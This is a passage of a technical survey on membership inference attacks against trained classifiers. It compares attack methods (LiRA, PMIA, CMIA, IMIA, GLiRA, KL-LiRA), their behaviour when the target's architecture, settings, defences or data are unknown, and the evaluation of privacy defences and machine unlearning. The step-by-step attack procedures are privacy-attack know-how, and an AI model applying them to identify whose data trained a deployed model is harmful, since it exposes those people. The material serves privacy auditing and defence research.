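An offline attacker has no models trained on the record under test, but does have models trained on similar records. The proxy attack, PMIA, uses these models to estimate the missing IN curve (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks*). It fits the curve to the shadow models' outputs on records they were trained on, either those in the same class as the tested record or the ten most similar to it. It fits the OUT curve to their outputs on the tested record, as usual, and calculates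 LiRA's ratio.

PMIA trains 256 models, as many as LiRA, so it saves no training compared with offline LiRA, but it avoids training new IN models for every batch of records. When Du, Li and colleagues reduced the number of models from 256 to 32, PMIA lost less of its power than LiRA because each PMIA model supplies several outputs for the IN curve instead of one.

The cascading attack, CMIA, uses what the attacker has already learned about some records to test the others. Suppose a dataset has two nearly identical pictures and the target model is very confident about both. Training on either one could explain the high confidence. If the attacker establishes that the first picture was in the training set, the model's confidence in the second is weaker evidence that the second was also in it.

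CMIA starts with an ordinary online attack and selects the records whose membership it predicts with the highest confidence. It then trains new shadow models on datasets that all include the apparent members and exclude the apparent non-members, so that these datasets are more like the target's training set. The attacker repeats this for up to ten rounds and uses the models from every round to make the final predictions.

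The full version of CMIA takes far longer to run than LiRA. On CIFAR-100 it took 71 hours on eight processors, compared with 10 for LiRA, and raised the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1% from 38% to 45%. But most of the gain came in the first few rounds. Du, Li and colleagues also tested a version with only 64 models per round, and another that picks the first set of records with a simple loss threshold, which requires no shadow models. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, both did better than LiRA in the same amount of time.

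### IMIA: copying the target

Two models trained in the same way on different data can give quite different outputs for the same picture. Ordinary shadow models show the whole range of this variation, even though the attacker cares about only one model, the target. IMIA, the attack by Du, Chen and colleagues, narrows the range by training shadow models to copy the target's outputs. The 2025 version of their paper explains that, statistically, a quantity varies less on average once the target's outputs are known.

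The offline version works as follows:

1. Train a model on the attacker's data with the true labels for a while, and save a copy.
2. Continue training the model to match the target's probabilities on the same data, giving most weight to the correct class and the most likely wrong one. The result is an OUT model.
3. Go back to the saved copy and train it briefly, with true labels, on the 100 records in each class that the target classifies with the lowest loss. The result is an IN model for those records.
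4. Repeat the first three steps ten times.
5. Calculate the mean of the OUT models' scaled confidences on the tested record, and the mean of the IN models' scaled confidences on the low-loss records from its class.

The score compares the target's scaled confidence φ with these two means:

(φ − μ_out)² − (φ − μ_in)²

Apart from a constant factor, this score is LiRA's log-ratio with one spread shared by everything. Using the means from the previous section, it is about 14.5 for the foggy ship and 0.06 for the clear one. Du, Chen and colleagues also tried fitting a separate normal curve to each set of outputs. On MNIST, this did worse than the simple score with few models and better with many, the same pattern as with ordinary shadow models.

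Part of IMIA's advantage comes from the copying. When ordinary shadow models replaced the imitating models and the rest of the attack stayed the same, the share of members found on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 3.4% to 1.5%. That was still more than the 0.9% that offline LiRA found with 256 models, so some of the advantage also comes from IMIA's IN models and its simple score.

### The methods compared

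The table shows the share of CIFAR-100 members that each attack found at an FPR of 0.1%. Results can be compared only between attacks on the same target. Du, Chen and colleagues attacked the WideResNet-28; Du, Li and colleagues attacked the ResNet-50; Liu and colleagues attacked the DenseNet-121; and Bai and colleagues attacked the ResNet-18.

| Target | Attack | Use | Models trained | Hours | Members found |
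|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28 | LiRA | offline | 256 | 285 | 2.7% |
| | RMIA | offline | 128 | 156 | 3.6% |
| | PMIA | offline | 256 | 287 | 5.0% |
| | IMIA | offline | 10 pairs | 13 | 7.3% |
| | LiRA | online | 256 | 288 | 18.0% |
| | RMIA | online | 128 | 154 | 5.1% |
| | IMIA | online | 10 | 14 | 19.8% |
| ResNet-50 | LiRA | online | 256 | 10 (8 processors) | 37.6% |
| | CMIA with LiRA | online | 256 per round | 71 (8 processors) | 45.4% |
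| DenseNet-121 | LiRA | offline | 64 | 28 | 13.2% |
| | RMIA | offline | 64 | 28 | 14.5% |
| | BMIA | offline | 1 | 0.4 | 13.1% |
| ResNet-18 | RMIA | online | 64 | 16 | 40% |
| | RMIA with SHAPOOL | online | 4 pools | 4 | 39% |

Offline LiRA found 13.2% of members with 64 models on one target but only 2.7% with 256 models on another. Carlini and colleagues had reported 22.3%. The targets and training sets differ, but this may not fully explain the gap. Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the original code for offline LiRA and got much weaker results than those published, as had two earlier groups. The large gains that new offline attacks report over LiRA may therefore be partly due to a weak baseline. Du, Chen and colleagues also used the default settings for every rival attack, and acknowledge that these may not be best for each dataset.

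IMIA's lead is much smaller online, where it found 19.8% of members and LiRA found 18.0%. The time it saves there is more impressive than the extra members it finds. IMIA and BMIA seem to need the least computation for an offline attack, but neither paper compares them, so it isn't clear which finds more members.

### What copying the target gives up

An attacker can reuse ordinary OUT models, SHAPOOL's pathways, PMIA's models and BMIA's single model against any number of targets, provided the targets' developers trained them in a similar way on similar data. IMIA's models copy one target, so the attacker has to train a new set for each. CMIA also requires a new set for each target, because its later rounds depend on what the attacker inferred about that target's training set.

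Having to repeat IMIA's training for each target model hardly matters in a single audit. In Du, Chen and colleagues' offline attack on CIFAR-10, IMIA took 6.7 hours and LiRA took 142. But a developer who tests every new version of a model spends the 6.7 hours each time and trains LiRA's models only once, so the total time is the same after about 21 versions. Compared with RMIA, whose 128 models took 80 hours, IMIA loses its advantage after about 12 versions.

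Copying also takes more queries. An ordinary attack sends the target only the records under test, plus any altered copies or population records for comparison. In IMIA, the attacker must also send the target all the data used to train the shadow models, and needs the full prediction vector for each record. A developer auditing its own model can do this easily, but an outsider has to pay for thousands of extra queries and risks attracting the provider's attention.

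## When the target's architecture, training settings or defences are unknown

An outside attacker seldom knows exactly how a developer trained the target. The architecture may be secret, few companies publish their learning rates, and some add a privacy defence without announcing it. The attacker has to guess, and every wrong guess makes the shadow models differ from the target. Some of these differences hardly affect the attack, but others can make the attacker miss more than nine-tenths of the members they would otherwise have found.

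### The wrong type of model

Salem and colleagues first tried a shadow model of a different type from the target, such as a random forest (many decision trees that vote on the answer) for a neural network target. They describe the results as "not very promising" and give no figures.

They addressed this by training one shadow model of each common type: a neural network, a random forest with 1,000 trees and a logistic regression. They trained all three on the same data, then trained a single attack classifier on the outputs of all three. They tested this mixture on the 100-class shopping data, against one target of each type.

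| Target | Precision, matched | Precision, mixture | Recall, matched | Recall, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The mixture did as well as a matched shadow model against the first two targets. Its results against the random forest were slightly worse. Half of the tested records were members, so these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 6% of non-members. The matched shadow model flagged almost none. This is probably because the same output can mean different things in different types of model. A top probability of 0.8 might be typical of members in a random forest and of non-members in a neural network, so a classifier trained on both can't fit either perfectly.

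The mixture always included the target's type, so it may not help an attacker whose target is of a type they didn't think of.

### The right type with the wrong settings

The developer of a neural network also chooses its hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't adjust. They include the number of hidden units, the strength of regularization and the batch size (the number of records processed between parameter updates). Salem and colleagues set all three in the shadow model to half the target's values, and then to double those values, again using the shopping data.

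| Shadow model's settings | Precision | Recall | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the target's | 0.89 | 0.86 | 11% |
| Halved | 0.86 | 0.83 | 14% |
| Doubled | 0.82 | 0.80 | 18% |

The result for halved settings may be noise, since the matched attack's precision also varies between tables, from 0.86 in the previous one to 0.89 here. Doubling the settings did more harm to the attack. Salem and colleagues call its performance "quite close" to the original, but it wrongly flagged about two-thirds more non-members.

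Changing all three settings together may also hide larger effects. More hidden units usually increase overfitting and stronger regularization reduces it, so the two changes could partly cancel out.

### Architecture, optimizer and augmentation

Carlini and colleagues measured how well LiRA works at an FPR of 0.1% when the attacker guesses wrong about the target's training, changing one part of the guess at a time. For each guess, they trained 64 shadow models and ran the online attack with a single estimate of spread shared by all records.

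They first varied the architecture, using three small convolutional networks (with 16, 32 or 64 filters) and three wide residual networks (of width 1, 2 or 10). The attack worked best when the shadow models had the target's architecture, but it worked nearly as well with a similar one, such as a residual network of width 1 in place of one of width 2. Within each family, the larger targets leaked more.

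They found the same with the published ResNet-34 mentioned earlier. The share of members found fell only from about 5% to 4% when they used ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 shadow models instead of matching ones. The comparison had only 10,000 non-member images, so an FPR of 0.1% allows ten false positives, and the difference may be partly chance. The attackers also had the original training code, so only the architecture was mismatched.

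The optimizer is the rule that turns the loss into parameter updates. It made little difference which of three common optimizers the developer or the attacker used (plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, or Adam).

Augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each picture, mattered most. The developer might use no augmentation, mirror images, mirror images with small shifts, or mirror images with small shifts and cutout, which blanks out part of the picture. A wrong guess about which of these the developer used hurts the attacker.

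First, augmentation affects how strongly a model memorizes a picture. Suppose the developer trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the foggy ship from the earlier example, and the attacker trains shadow models only on the original. The IN models train on the same picture in every pass over the data and become extremely confident about it, while the target trains on a slightly different version each time and ends up less confident. The target's output then falls short of the IN curve, and the attacker may mistake a member for a non-member.

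The attacker also uses the same guess to choose which altered copies to send to the target. If the developer trained on shifted copies and the attacker sends only mirror images, the attack misses some of what the model memorized.

The choice of optimizer probably matters less because all three can produce a model that fits its training data closely, so the gap between members and non-members stays similar.

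### When a wrong architecture ruins the attack

*Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues, 2025) reports a much worse result for transfer learning, in which a developer adapts a network that someone else has trained on a large public dataset to a small private one. The researchers took networks trained on ImageNet-21K and adapted them using 50 or 100 pictures per class from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

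The two networks were a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which have very different designs. When the attacker's shadow models used the wrong architecture, the share of members found at an FPR of 0.1% fell by nearly 93%. For example, an attack that would have found 10% of members with the right architecture would find less than 1%.

The two results are compatible if the effect depends on how different the architectures are. A ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 are versions of the same design, and Carlini and colleagues trained all their models from scratch on the same kind of pictures. In the architecture test by Pradhan and colleagues, the developer trained only the network's last layer, so what it learned depended on how the rest of the network represents a picture. A picture's representation may be unusual in a vision transformer but ordinary in a ResNet, and the attacker then learns from the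 shadow models to expect the wrong outputs.

A third comparison shows that the effect of using the wrong architecture can be hard to predict. In *GLiRA*, Galichin, Pautov and colleagues (2024) attacked a ResNet-34 using offline LiRA with either ResNet-34 or VGG16 shadow models. VGG16 is an older convolutional network without the shortcut connections that define a ResNet. Using VGG16 reduced the share of members found on CIFAR-100 by about a quarter, but the attack did slightly better with VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10. The improvement is hard to explain, and at least on CIFAR-10 it is based on about ten false positives. An auditor who wants to know how much an outsider could learn should therefore try several architectures, rather than assume that not knowing the right one weakens the attack by a fixed amount.

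### Choosing hyperparameters by matching the target's outputs

Pradhan and colleagues found that when an attacker knows the architecture but not the hyperparameters, tuning each shadow model to be as accurate as possible works badly, even though the developer presumably tuned the target the same way. At a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, this approach found on average only a quarter as many members as LiRA with the target's own hyperparameters.

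Many settings can give similar accuracy but very different confidence on individual records. Tuning each shadow model separately also gives the models different settings, which spreads out the IN and OUT curves until they overlap.

Their alternative, KL-LiRA, looks for settings that make a shadow model's outputs resemble the target's:

1. Choose some of the shadow datasets and tune the hyperparameters on each for accuracy. This gives a list of candidate settings.
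2. Train one or more shadow models with each candidate.
3. Query the target with each shadow model's training set and calculate the mean and variance of its losses. Do the same for the shadow model's own losses on that set.
4. Measure how far apart the two distributions are, and average the result over all shadow models with the same settings.
5. Train all the shadow models with the candidate that has the smallest average distance, then run LiRA as usual.

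The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two normal curves:

D = ½ [(μ_S − μ_T)² / σ_S² + σ_T² / σ_S² − ln(σ_T² / σ_S²) − 1]

Here μ_T and σ_T are the mean and standard deviation of the target's losses, and μ_S and σ_S are the same quantities for the shadow model. The distance is zero if the two curves are identical. In an invented example, the target's losses have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A candidate shadow model with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.42 has a distance of about 0.009. A more overfitted candidate, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, has a distance of 2.8. The attacker would choose the first, even if the second were more accurate.

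On average, KL-LiRA found nearly as many members at an FPR of 0.1% as LiRA did with the correct hyperparameters. On one ResNet-50 target, though, it found 88% as many. The learning rates it chose were close to the target's, but the batch sizes were not, so the batch size apparently mattered less. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that keeping hyperparameters secret doesn't protect privacy.

KL-LiRA needs extra training to tune its candidates. Pradhan and colleagues found that 16 candidates were enough, with one shadow model each and 20 training runs to tune each candidate. By their formula, an attack with 128 shadow models then requires training 447 models in total. The obvious approach, tuning all 128 for accuracy, would require 2,560 and is less effective.

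The main experiments on KL-LiRA all used transfer learning, where training is quick, and the attacker had to guess only the learning rate and batch size. When the attacker also had to guess the number of passes over the training data, KL-LiRA found far fewer members. (The reported figure, "0.62× lower", could mean a drop of either 38% or 62%.) KL-LiRA matched LiRA in the one test on models trained from scratch, but that test used a very small network on handwritten digits, so it is weak evidence of how KL-LiRA would perform on large models.

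The shadow datasets also overlapped with the target's training set. This overlap may help the matching step more than the attack itself. Step 3 measures the shadow model only on records it trained on, and with overlapping data, the target trained on many of them too. If an outsider's data contained none of the target's records, the procedure would compare a shadow model's losses on members with the target's losses on non-members. It might then favor settings that overfit less than the target's. Pradhan and colleagues leave open the effect of using separate datasets.

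### Copying the target's outputs directly

The attacker can also skip the search for hyperparameters and train the shadow models to reproduce the target's outputs. This is called distillation, and IMIA, described in the previous section, relies on it. Galichin and colleagues used it earlier in GLiRA, specifically for attackers who don't know the architecture. The attack trains only OUT models:

1. Draw a random training set from data that the target has not trained on.
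2. Query the target with these records.
3. Train a shadow model to give the same outputs as the target, ignoring the true labels.
4. Repeat until there are enough shadow models. The experiments used 128.
5. Test each record with the offline LiRA score.

A shadow model trained this way should reproduce the target's general behaviour, such as its typical confidence, without training on the record under test. If the target is still much more confident about that record than the shadow models are, the target was probably trained on it.

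Galichin and colleagues tried two ways of matching the outputs. One matches the probabilities. The other matches the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities in its last step. A black-box attacker usually can't see the logits, but can estimate them from the K class probabilities:

z_k = ln p_k − (1/K) Σ_j ln p_j

Estimating the logits this way assumes that each record's logits add up to zero. Galichin and colleagues found that the sum was very close to zero in the networks they checked, and that the attack worked about as well with estimated logits as with real ones.

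The table gives the share of members found at an FPR of 0.1%. The target was always a ResNet-34.

| Attack | Shadow models | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA, offline | ResNet-34 | 2.3% | 9.1% | 3.2% |
| LiRA, offline | VGG16 | 3.2% | 6.6% | 3.9% |
| GLiRA, matching probabilities | ResNet-34 | 5.3% | 14.5% | 6.8% |
| GLiRA, matching probabilities | VGG16 | 4.0% | 10.5% | 5.9% |
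| GLiRA, matching logits | ResNet-34 | 6.1% | 17.6% | 5.0% |
| GLiRA, matching logits | VGG16 | 4.7% | 14.7% | 4.9% |

GLiRA found more members with the wrong architecture than LiRA did with the right one, on all three datasets. GLiRA still did worse with the wrong architecture than with the right one, so copying the target's outputs doesn't fully make up for the mismatch. The baseline was also weak, since offline LiRA's AUC on CIFAR-10 was only 0.51.

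Distillation can also help when the size of the target's training set is unknown. When the target had 50,000 training images and the shadow models had 75,000, LiRA did notably worse than with equal sizes, while GLiRA hardly changed. Galichin and colleagues suspect that shadow models trained on more data generalize better and so behave less like the target. An attacker with plenty of data may therefore do better to use only some of it for each shadow model.

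### Defences that change the output

The attacker has to copy the target's defences along with the rest of its setup. The simplest defences don't change the model but limit what users see, for example by rounding the probabilities it outputs.

Suppose the service that classifies the two ship photographs rounds to two decimal places and returns 1.00 for both. An output of 1.00 means a probability of at least 0.995, or at least 5.3 on the log-odds scale. With the curves from the earlier example, about 68% of IN models and 1.4% of OUT models would return 1.00 for the foggy ship, a ratio of about 48. For the clear ship, the shares are 76% and 58%, a ratio of 1.3. The attacker can still tell that 1.00 is strong evidence of membership for the foggy ship but not for the clear one.

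This only works if the attacker rounds the shadow models' outputs too. An attacker who takes 1.00 literally has to calculate the log-odds of a probability of 1, which is infinite. Replacing the 1 with 0.9999999 gives log-odds of about 16, far above both curves. The ratio for the clear ship then rises from 1.3, which is almost no evidence of membership, to about 180, which looks like strong evidence only because the target's outputs were rounded and the shadow models' were not.

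Returning only the predicted class removes much more information. It cut the accuracy of Shokri and colleagues' attack on one shopping model from 92% to 66%. That model classified 66% of new records correctly. If it classified nearly all of its training records correctly, an attacker who guessed that every correctly classified record was in the training data would be right about 67% of the time, so the shadow models gave no advantage over this simple rule.

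An attacker can recover some of the lost information by sending altered copies of a record and checking whether the model still classifies them correctly. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2021 that these attacks could match the average accuracy of shadow-model attacks, but that nobody had shown whether they work at low false-positive rates.

Some defences return a full prediction vector but make its numbers meaningless. HAMP, for example, replaces the model's probabilities with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. An attack that relies on the exact probabilities will fail, but a label-only attack can still use the predicted class. MemGuard, discussed earlier, has the same weakness.

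### Defences that change the training

Other defences try to make the model memorize less. A fair test requires training the shadow models with the same defence as the target, as Salem and colleagues did for two methods of their own. One of these, dropout, reduced the attack's precision on CIFAR-100 from 0.95 to 0.61 and its recall from 0.95 to 0.60, while the target's accuracy on new images fell only from 22% to 21%. On a shopping dataset with 50 classes, the target's accuracy rose from 72% to 83%.

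The other defence was stacking, which trains two models on separate data and a third on their outputs. It helped on a collection of newsgroup posts, where dropout had made almost no difference.

The shadow models used the same defences, so these drops probably mean that the targets really did leak less on average. Precision and recall here are averages over all records, so they don't show whether the most exposed records became safer.

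Differential privacy is the only defence here with a mathematical guarantee. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how much each record can change the parameters in one step (clipping) and then adds random noise. The strength of the guarantee depends on two numbers, ε and δ, and smaller values are stricter. Whatever shadow models the attacker trains, the following holds:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With ε at 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can find at most 0.27% of members. With ε at 8, the bound rises to about 298%, so it sets no limit.

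In practice, much weaker guarantees than that can defeat the usual attacks. Pradhan and colleagues found that LiRA and its variants fell far short of the theoretical limit when ε was 8. The results still depended on the attacker's guesses, which now included the clipping limit. At an FPR of 0.1%, KL-LiRA found 1.4 times as many members as tuning for accuracy did, but fewer than LiRA with the correct settings.

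Carlini and colleagues found that even clipping without noise weakened LiRA considerably. Adding a little noise made it no better than guessing on CIFAR-10 models with 74% to 77% accuracy, although the formal guarantee was far too weak to ensure this. But these results are for ordinary pictures. In the experiment by Rita and colleagues described earlier, all the test pictures had wrong labels, and an attack with shadow models still found 12% of members despite differential privacy.

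### How shadow models without the defence can mislead

Testing a defended target with undefended shadow models can make the defence look much better than it is. RelaxLoss, for example, is a defence that stops the model from fitting its training data too closely. Whenever the loss on a batch falls below a set level, training may take a step that raises it again. Members then get less confident outputs than they would from an undefended model.

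Suppose this has the following effect on the foggy ship (the numbers for the defended models are invented):

| | Undefended models | Defended models |
|---|---|---|
| IN mean | 6 | 3 |
| OUT mean | 2 | 1 |
| Standard deviation, IN and OUT | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The picture of the ship is a member, and the defended target gives it a value of 3. An auditor with undefended shadow models calculates a ratio of about 0.17, concludes that the picture is probably a non-member, and would report that the defence worked. With defended shadow models, the ratio is about 3,000. The defence has moved the two means closer together but reduced the spread even more, so the picture is easier to identify as a member than it was without the defence.

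In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested five defences, including HAMP and RelaxLoss, on CIFAR-10, using versions of LiRA adapted to each. They found about ten times as much leakage as with a standard evaluation, and the defences ranked in a completely different order.

That factor of ten reflects both the adapted attack and a change in which records were tested. Aerni and colleagues used canaries, pictures chosen to be especially vulnerable, instead of ordinary ones. They argue that averages can hide a total failure to protect someone. They imagine a "defence" that only outputs whether one particular person's record was in the training set. In a test with 25,000 members, an attacker would identify one of them, for a TPR of 0.004%, and the defence would pass.

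Their procedure also avoids the mismatch problem, because every shadow model has the same defence as the target. For each defence, they trained 64 models on the same 49,500 pictures and added each of 500 canaries to the training data of a random half of the models. They then attacked each model in turn, using the other 63 as its shadow models. This gives 32,000 guesses per defence, one for each canary on each model, which is enough to measure an FPR of 0.1%.

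Copying the training procedure isn't always enough, because the attack also has to measure the right signal. One of the five defences first trains most of the network on unlabelled pictures, then adds a simple classifier that learns from the labels. The network may memorize pictures in the first stage, and an attack that uses only the confidence in the correct class could miss this. Mislabelled pictures are usually good canaries, but they reveal little about a training stage that ignores labels.

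When Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD to keep the model accurate, none of the five defences did as well. To get very high accuracy, they had to use so little noise that the formal guarantee was meaningless, with an ε above 100 million in some cases. A developer considering a defence without a guarantee should compare it with DP-SGD tuned this way, and attack both with shadow models trained in the same way as the target.

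### Checking whether a model has forgotten a record

The same problem affects tests of machine unlearning, which tries to remove a record's influence from a finished model, for instance after someone asks a company to delete their data. Retraining from scratch without the record does this reliably but takes a lot of computation. Inexact unlearning methods adjust the existing model instead. Unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is indistinguishable from one that never trained on the record, so a membership attack is the natural test.

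Ordinary shadow models are the wrong comparison here because their IN models have only been trained on the record, whereas the target has been trained on it and then put through unlearning. Some unlearning methods raise the loss on the record, and they can raise it too far. Suppose OUT models give the foggy ship a value of 2, ordinary IN models give it 6, and models that have unlearned it give it −1, all with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the target's value is −1, an auditor with ordinary shadow models gets a ratio of about 1 to 7,000 and concludes that the unlearning worked completely. An auditor whose IN models have also unlearned the picture gets a ratio of about 7 to 1 in favor of its having been in the training set, because the target is less confident about the picture than models that never trained on it usually are.

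Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, describe earlier tests that trained the attack classifier of Shokri and colleagues on ordinary shadow models and then used it on an unlearned target. A more recent test may have the same mismatch between shadow models and target. Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks*, used unlearning as a defence for the most exposed records. With one unlearning method on a simple CIFAR-10 model, the attack's accuracy on the forgotten records fell from 82.8% to 77%. They describe their five shadow models as having the target's architecture but don't mention unlearning anything from them. If the shadow models were ordinary ones, some of the drop may come from the mismatch.

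Hayes and colleagues adapted LiRA to the problem. Their attack, U-LiRA, works as follows for one record:

1. Train a model on a random dataset that includes the record.
2. Apply the unlearning method to remove the record, and store the model's scaled confidence on it.
3. Train another model on the same dataset without the record, and store its scaled confidence too.
4. Repeat these steps, then fit one normal curve to the values from the unlearned models and another to the values from the retrained ones.
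5. Compare the target's value with the two curves, as in LiRA.

Doing this separately for every record would take too much training, so they started with 256 CIFAR-10 models and made each one forget 40 different sets of 200 images. This gave 10,240 unlearned models, half of which served as targets and half as shadow models. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) had reported a similar attack on a far larger scale, with 10,000 unlearning runs for each of 256 models. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) later used only 50 starting models, with 40 forget sets for each.

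Before unlearning, U-LiRA and a simpler attack were both right more than 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, the simpler attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which suggests that the models had forgotten almost all the data they were meant to forget. But U-LiRA did better than the simpler attack in nearly all cases, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that earlier tests had substantially overestimated how much privacy unlearning provides.

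This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from unlearning the shadow models, because the simpler attack didn't use any. It learned from the unlearned target's own outputs on some of the forgotten pictures, so there was no mismatch between shadow models and target. Its main disadvantage was that it applied one rule to every picture, while U-LiRA tested each one separately.

Unlearning can also increase the privacy risk for people who did not ask for their data to be removed. Hayes and colleagues found that the same two methods increased leakage for more than half of the training records that the model was supposed to keep. An auditor should therefore test those records as well, using IN models that have unlearned other records but kept the one under test.

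## When the shadow data come from a different population

An attacker who can't get data like the target's can still train a shadow model on unrelated data. Salem and colleagues call this a data transferring attack. They trained a shadow model to sort newsgroup posts by topic, then used its outputs to attack a model that classified CIFAR-100 images. The attack had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.93, compared with 0.95 for both when the shadow model was trained on CIFAR-100 images.

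### Why a text model can help attack an image model

The attack classifier's only input is the sorted top three probabilities described earlier, so it doesn't matter that one model was trained on posts and the other on pictures, or that one has 20 classes and the other has 100. The shadow model only has to show how an overfitted model's outputs differ between members and non-members, which it can do without imitating the target.

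Suppose the newsgroup model typically returns (0.98, 0.01, 0.005) for members and (0.55, 0.20, 0.10) for non-members (the numbers are invented). The attack classifier learns that one dominant probability suggests membership. If the image model has overfitted about as badly, the same rule works on it. But if the image model is well trained and gives most new pictures a top probability of 0.95, the rule will wrongly label most non-members as members.

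The table shows Salem and colleagues' results for individual pairs. Half of the tested records were members, so the false-positive rates can be calculated from the precision and recall. The last column is for a shadow model trained on the same kind of data as the target.

| Shadow data | Target data | Precision | Recall | Implied FPR | Implied FPR, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | CIFAR-100 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 6% | 5% |
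| Photographs of faces | CIFAR-100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5% | 5% |
| Shopping, 10 classes | Newsgroup posts | 0.93 | 0.92 | 7% | 12% |
| Location check-ins (Google) | Shopping, 100 classes (Google) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 20% | 10% |
| Shopping, 100 classes (Google) | Location check-ins (Google) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 12% | 11% |

Shopping data even worked better against the newsgroup model than newsgroup data did. For the last two rows, Salem and colleagues trained both models with Google's service. There, replacing shopping data with location data doubled the share of non-members wrongly flagged, while replacing location data with shopping data weakened the attack much less.

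The attack also failed for some pairs, such as handwritten digits and the 10-class shopping data. Salem and colleagues plotted the top three probabilities for both datasets and found no clear clusters of members and non-members. For CIFAR-100 and the newsgroup posts, the same kind of plot showed tight clusters, and one boundary separated members from non-members in both datasets.

The 10-class shopping data therefore worked well against one target and failed when paired with another dataset. An attacker can't tell whether a shadow dataset is suitable without knowing something about the target's outputs. Salem and colleagues used this attack's best result for each target when they compared it with their other attacks, but an outsider can't find the best shadow dataset because they have no known members to test it on.

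The CIFAR-100 target was also badly overfitted and easy to attack. Flagging every correctly classified image would have been right 89% of the time, as calculated earlier, compared with about 94% for the newsgroup attack. The result shows that badly overfitted models behave in similar ways whatever their data, but it is weak evidence that unrelated data would help attack a well-trained model.

### Why attacks on individual records are more sensitive

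LiRA and similar attacks depend more on the population the shadow data come from, because an image that is ordinary in one collection may be unusual in another.

In the foggy ship example, OUT models from the right population give the ship an average scaled confidence of 2, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Suppose the attacker's collection has hardly any pictures taken in fog, and shadow models trained on it give the ship an average of −1, with a standard deviation of 1. A target that trained on other foggy pictures but not on this ship might give it a value of 2. The offline score would be 0.5 with the right shadow models but 0.999 with the wrong ones, so an attacker who flags scores above 0.99 would wrongly call the picture a member.

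The shift raises some records' scores much more than others', so an attacker can't correct for it just by raising the threshold. The most affected records can end up at the top of the list, where an attacker looks for the records most certain to be members.

Carlini and colleagues tested this with a target trained on CIFAR-10 and 128 OUT models trained on the ImageNet pictures in CINIC-10. The attack found fewer members at low false-positive rates than it did without the shift, but surprisingly, its AUC was much higher.

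The two measures can move in opposite directions because they depend on different parts of the ranking. Suppose a test has 10,000 non-members, and a shift pushes 50 of them above nearly all the members. An FPR of 0.1% allows only ten false positives, so the attacker has to set the threshold above 40 of those 50, and nearly all the members fall below it. The AUC compares every member with every non-member, so misplacing 50 of the 10,000 lowers it by at most 0.005. A slight improvement in the order of the other records would outweigh that loss.

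This explains how the AUC could rise while the TPR fell, but not why it rose, which Carlini and colleagues left open. The AUC may have risen because the tested non-members came from ImageNet. Compared with the shadow models, the target would then be less confident about the non-members and more confident about CIFAR-10 pictures. The attack could tell the two groups apart by their source, regardless of which pictures the target had trained on. If the non-members came from CIFAR-10, something else must have raised the AUC.

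Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran a similar test in which all the tested pictures came from CIFAR-10. The targets were also trained on CIFAR-10, and the shadow models on either CIFAR-10 or CINIC-10. These are the results for offline attacks with four shadow models:

| Attack | AUC, same data | AUC, CINIC-10 | TPR at 0.01% FPR, same data | TPR at 0.01% FPR, CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 0.635 | 0.615 | 0.65% | 0.04% |
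| LiRA | 0.546 | 0.552 | 0.97% | 0.03% |
| RMIA | 0.710 | 0.668 | 2.91% | 0.22% |

With shadow models trained on a different dataset, LiRA's AUC hardly changed, but it found 97% fewer members. RMIA's AUC fell by only 0.04, but it found about 55 of the target's 25,000 members instead of 730. RMIA still had the highest AUC, and Zarifzadeh and colleagues conclude that it remains effective with shadow models that someone has already trained on another dataset, which would save the attacker all the training. However, an attacker who wants to identify particular people would correctly identify over 90% fewer of them.

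The shift may also have been fairly mild. CINIC-10 includes the CIFAR-10 images, so unless Zarifzadeh and colleagues removed them, the shadow models' training data included some images from the target's population.

### A test in which every attack failed

Wang and colleagues trained the shadow models only on the CIFAR-10 pictures in CINIC-10 and the target only on its ImageNet pictures, using 30,000 pictures from each source. The table compares the results with those from an evenly mixed version of the dataset, in which the target and shadow models had the same kind of data.

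| Attack | AUC, same mixture | AUC, different sources | TPR at 0.1% FPR, same mixture | TPR at 0.1% FPR, different sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss trajectory | 0.673 | 0.501 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Ye and colleagues | 0.615 | 0.506 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| LiRA | 0.601 | 0.505 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| OUT average (Watson and colleagues) | 0.623 | 0.499 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| All four combined | 0.807 | 0.796 | 0.9% | 1.1% |

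The loss-trajectory attack trains a copy of the target and tracks how each record's loss changes during training. For the last row, Wang and colleagues ran every attack six times and flagged a record if at least one attack classified it as a member in all six runs.

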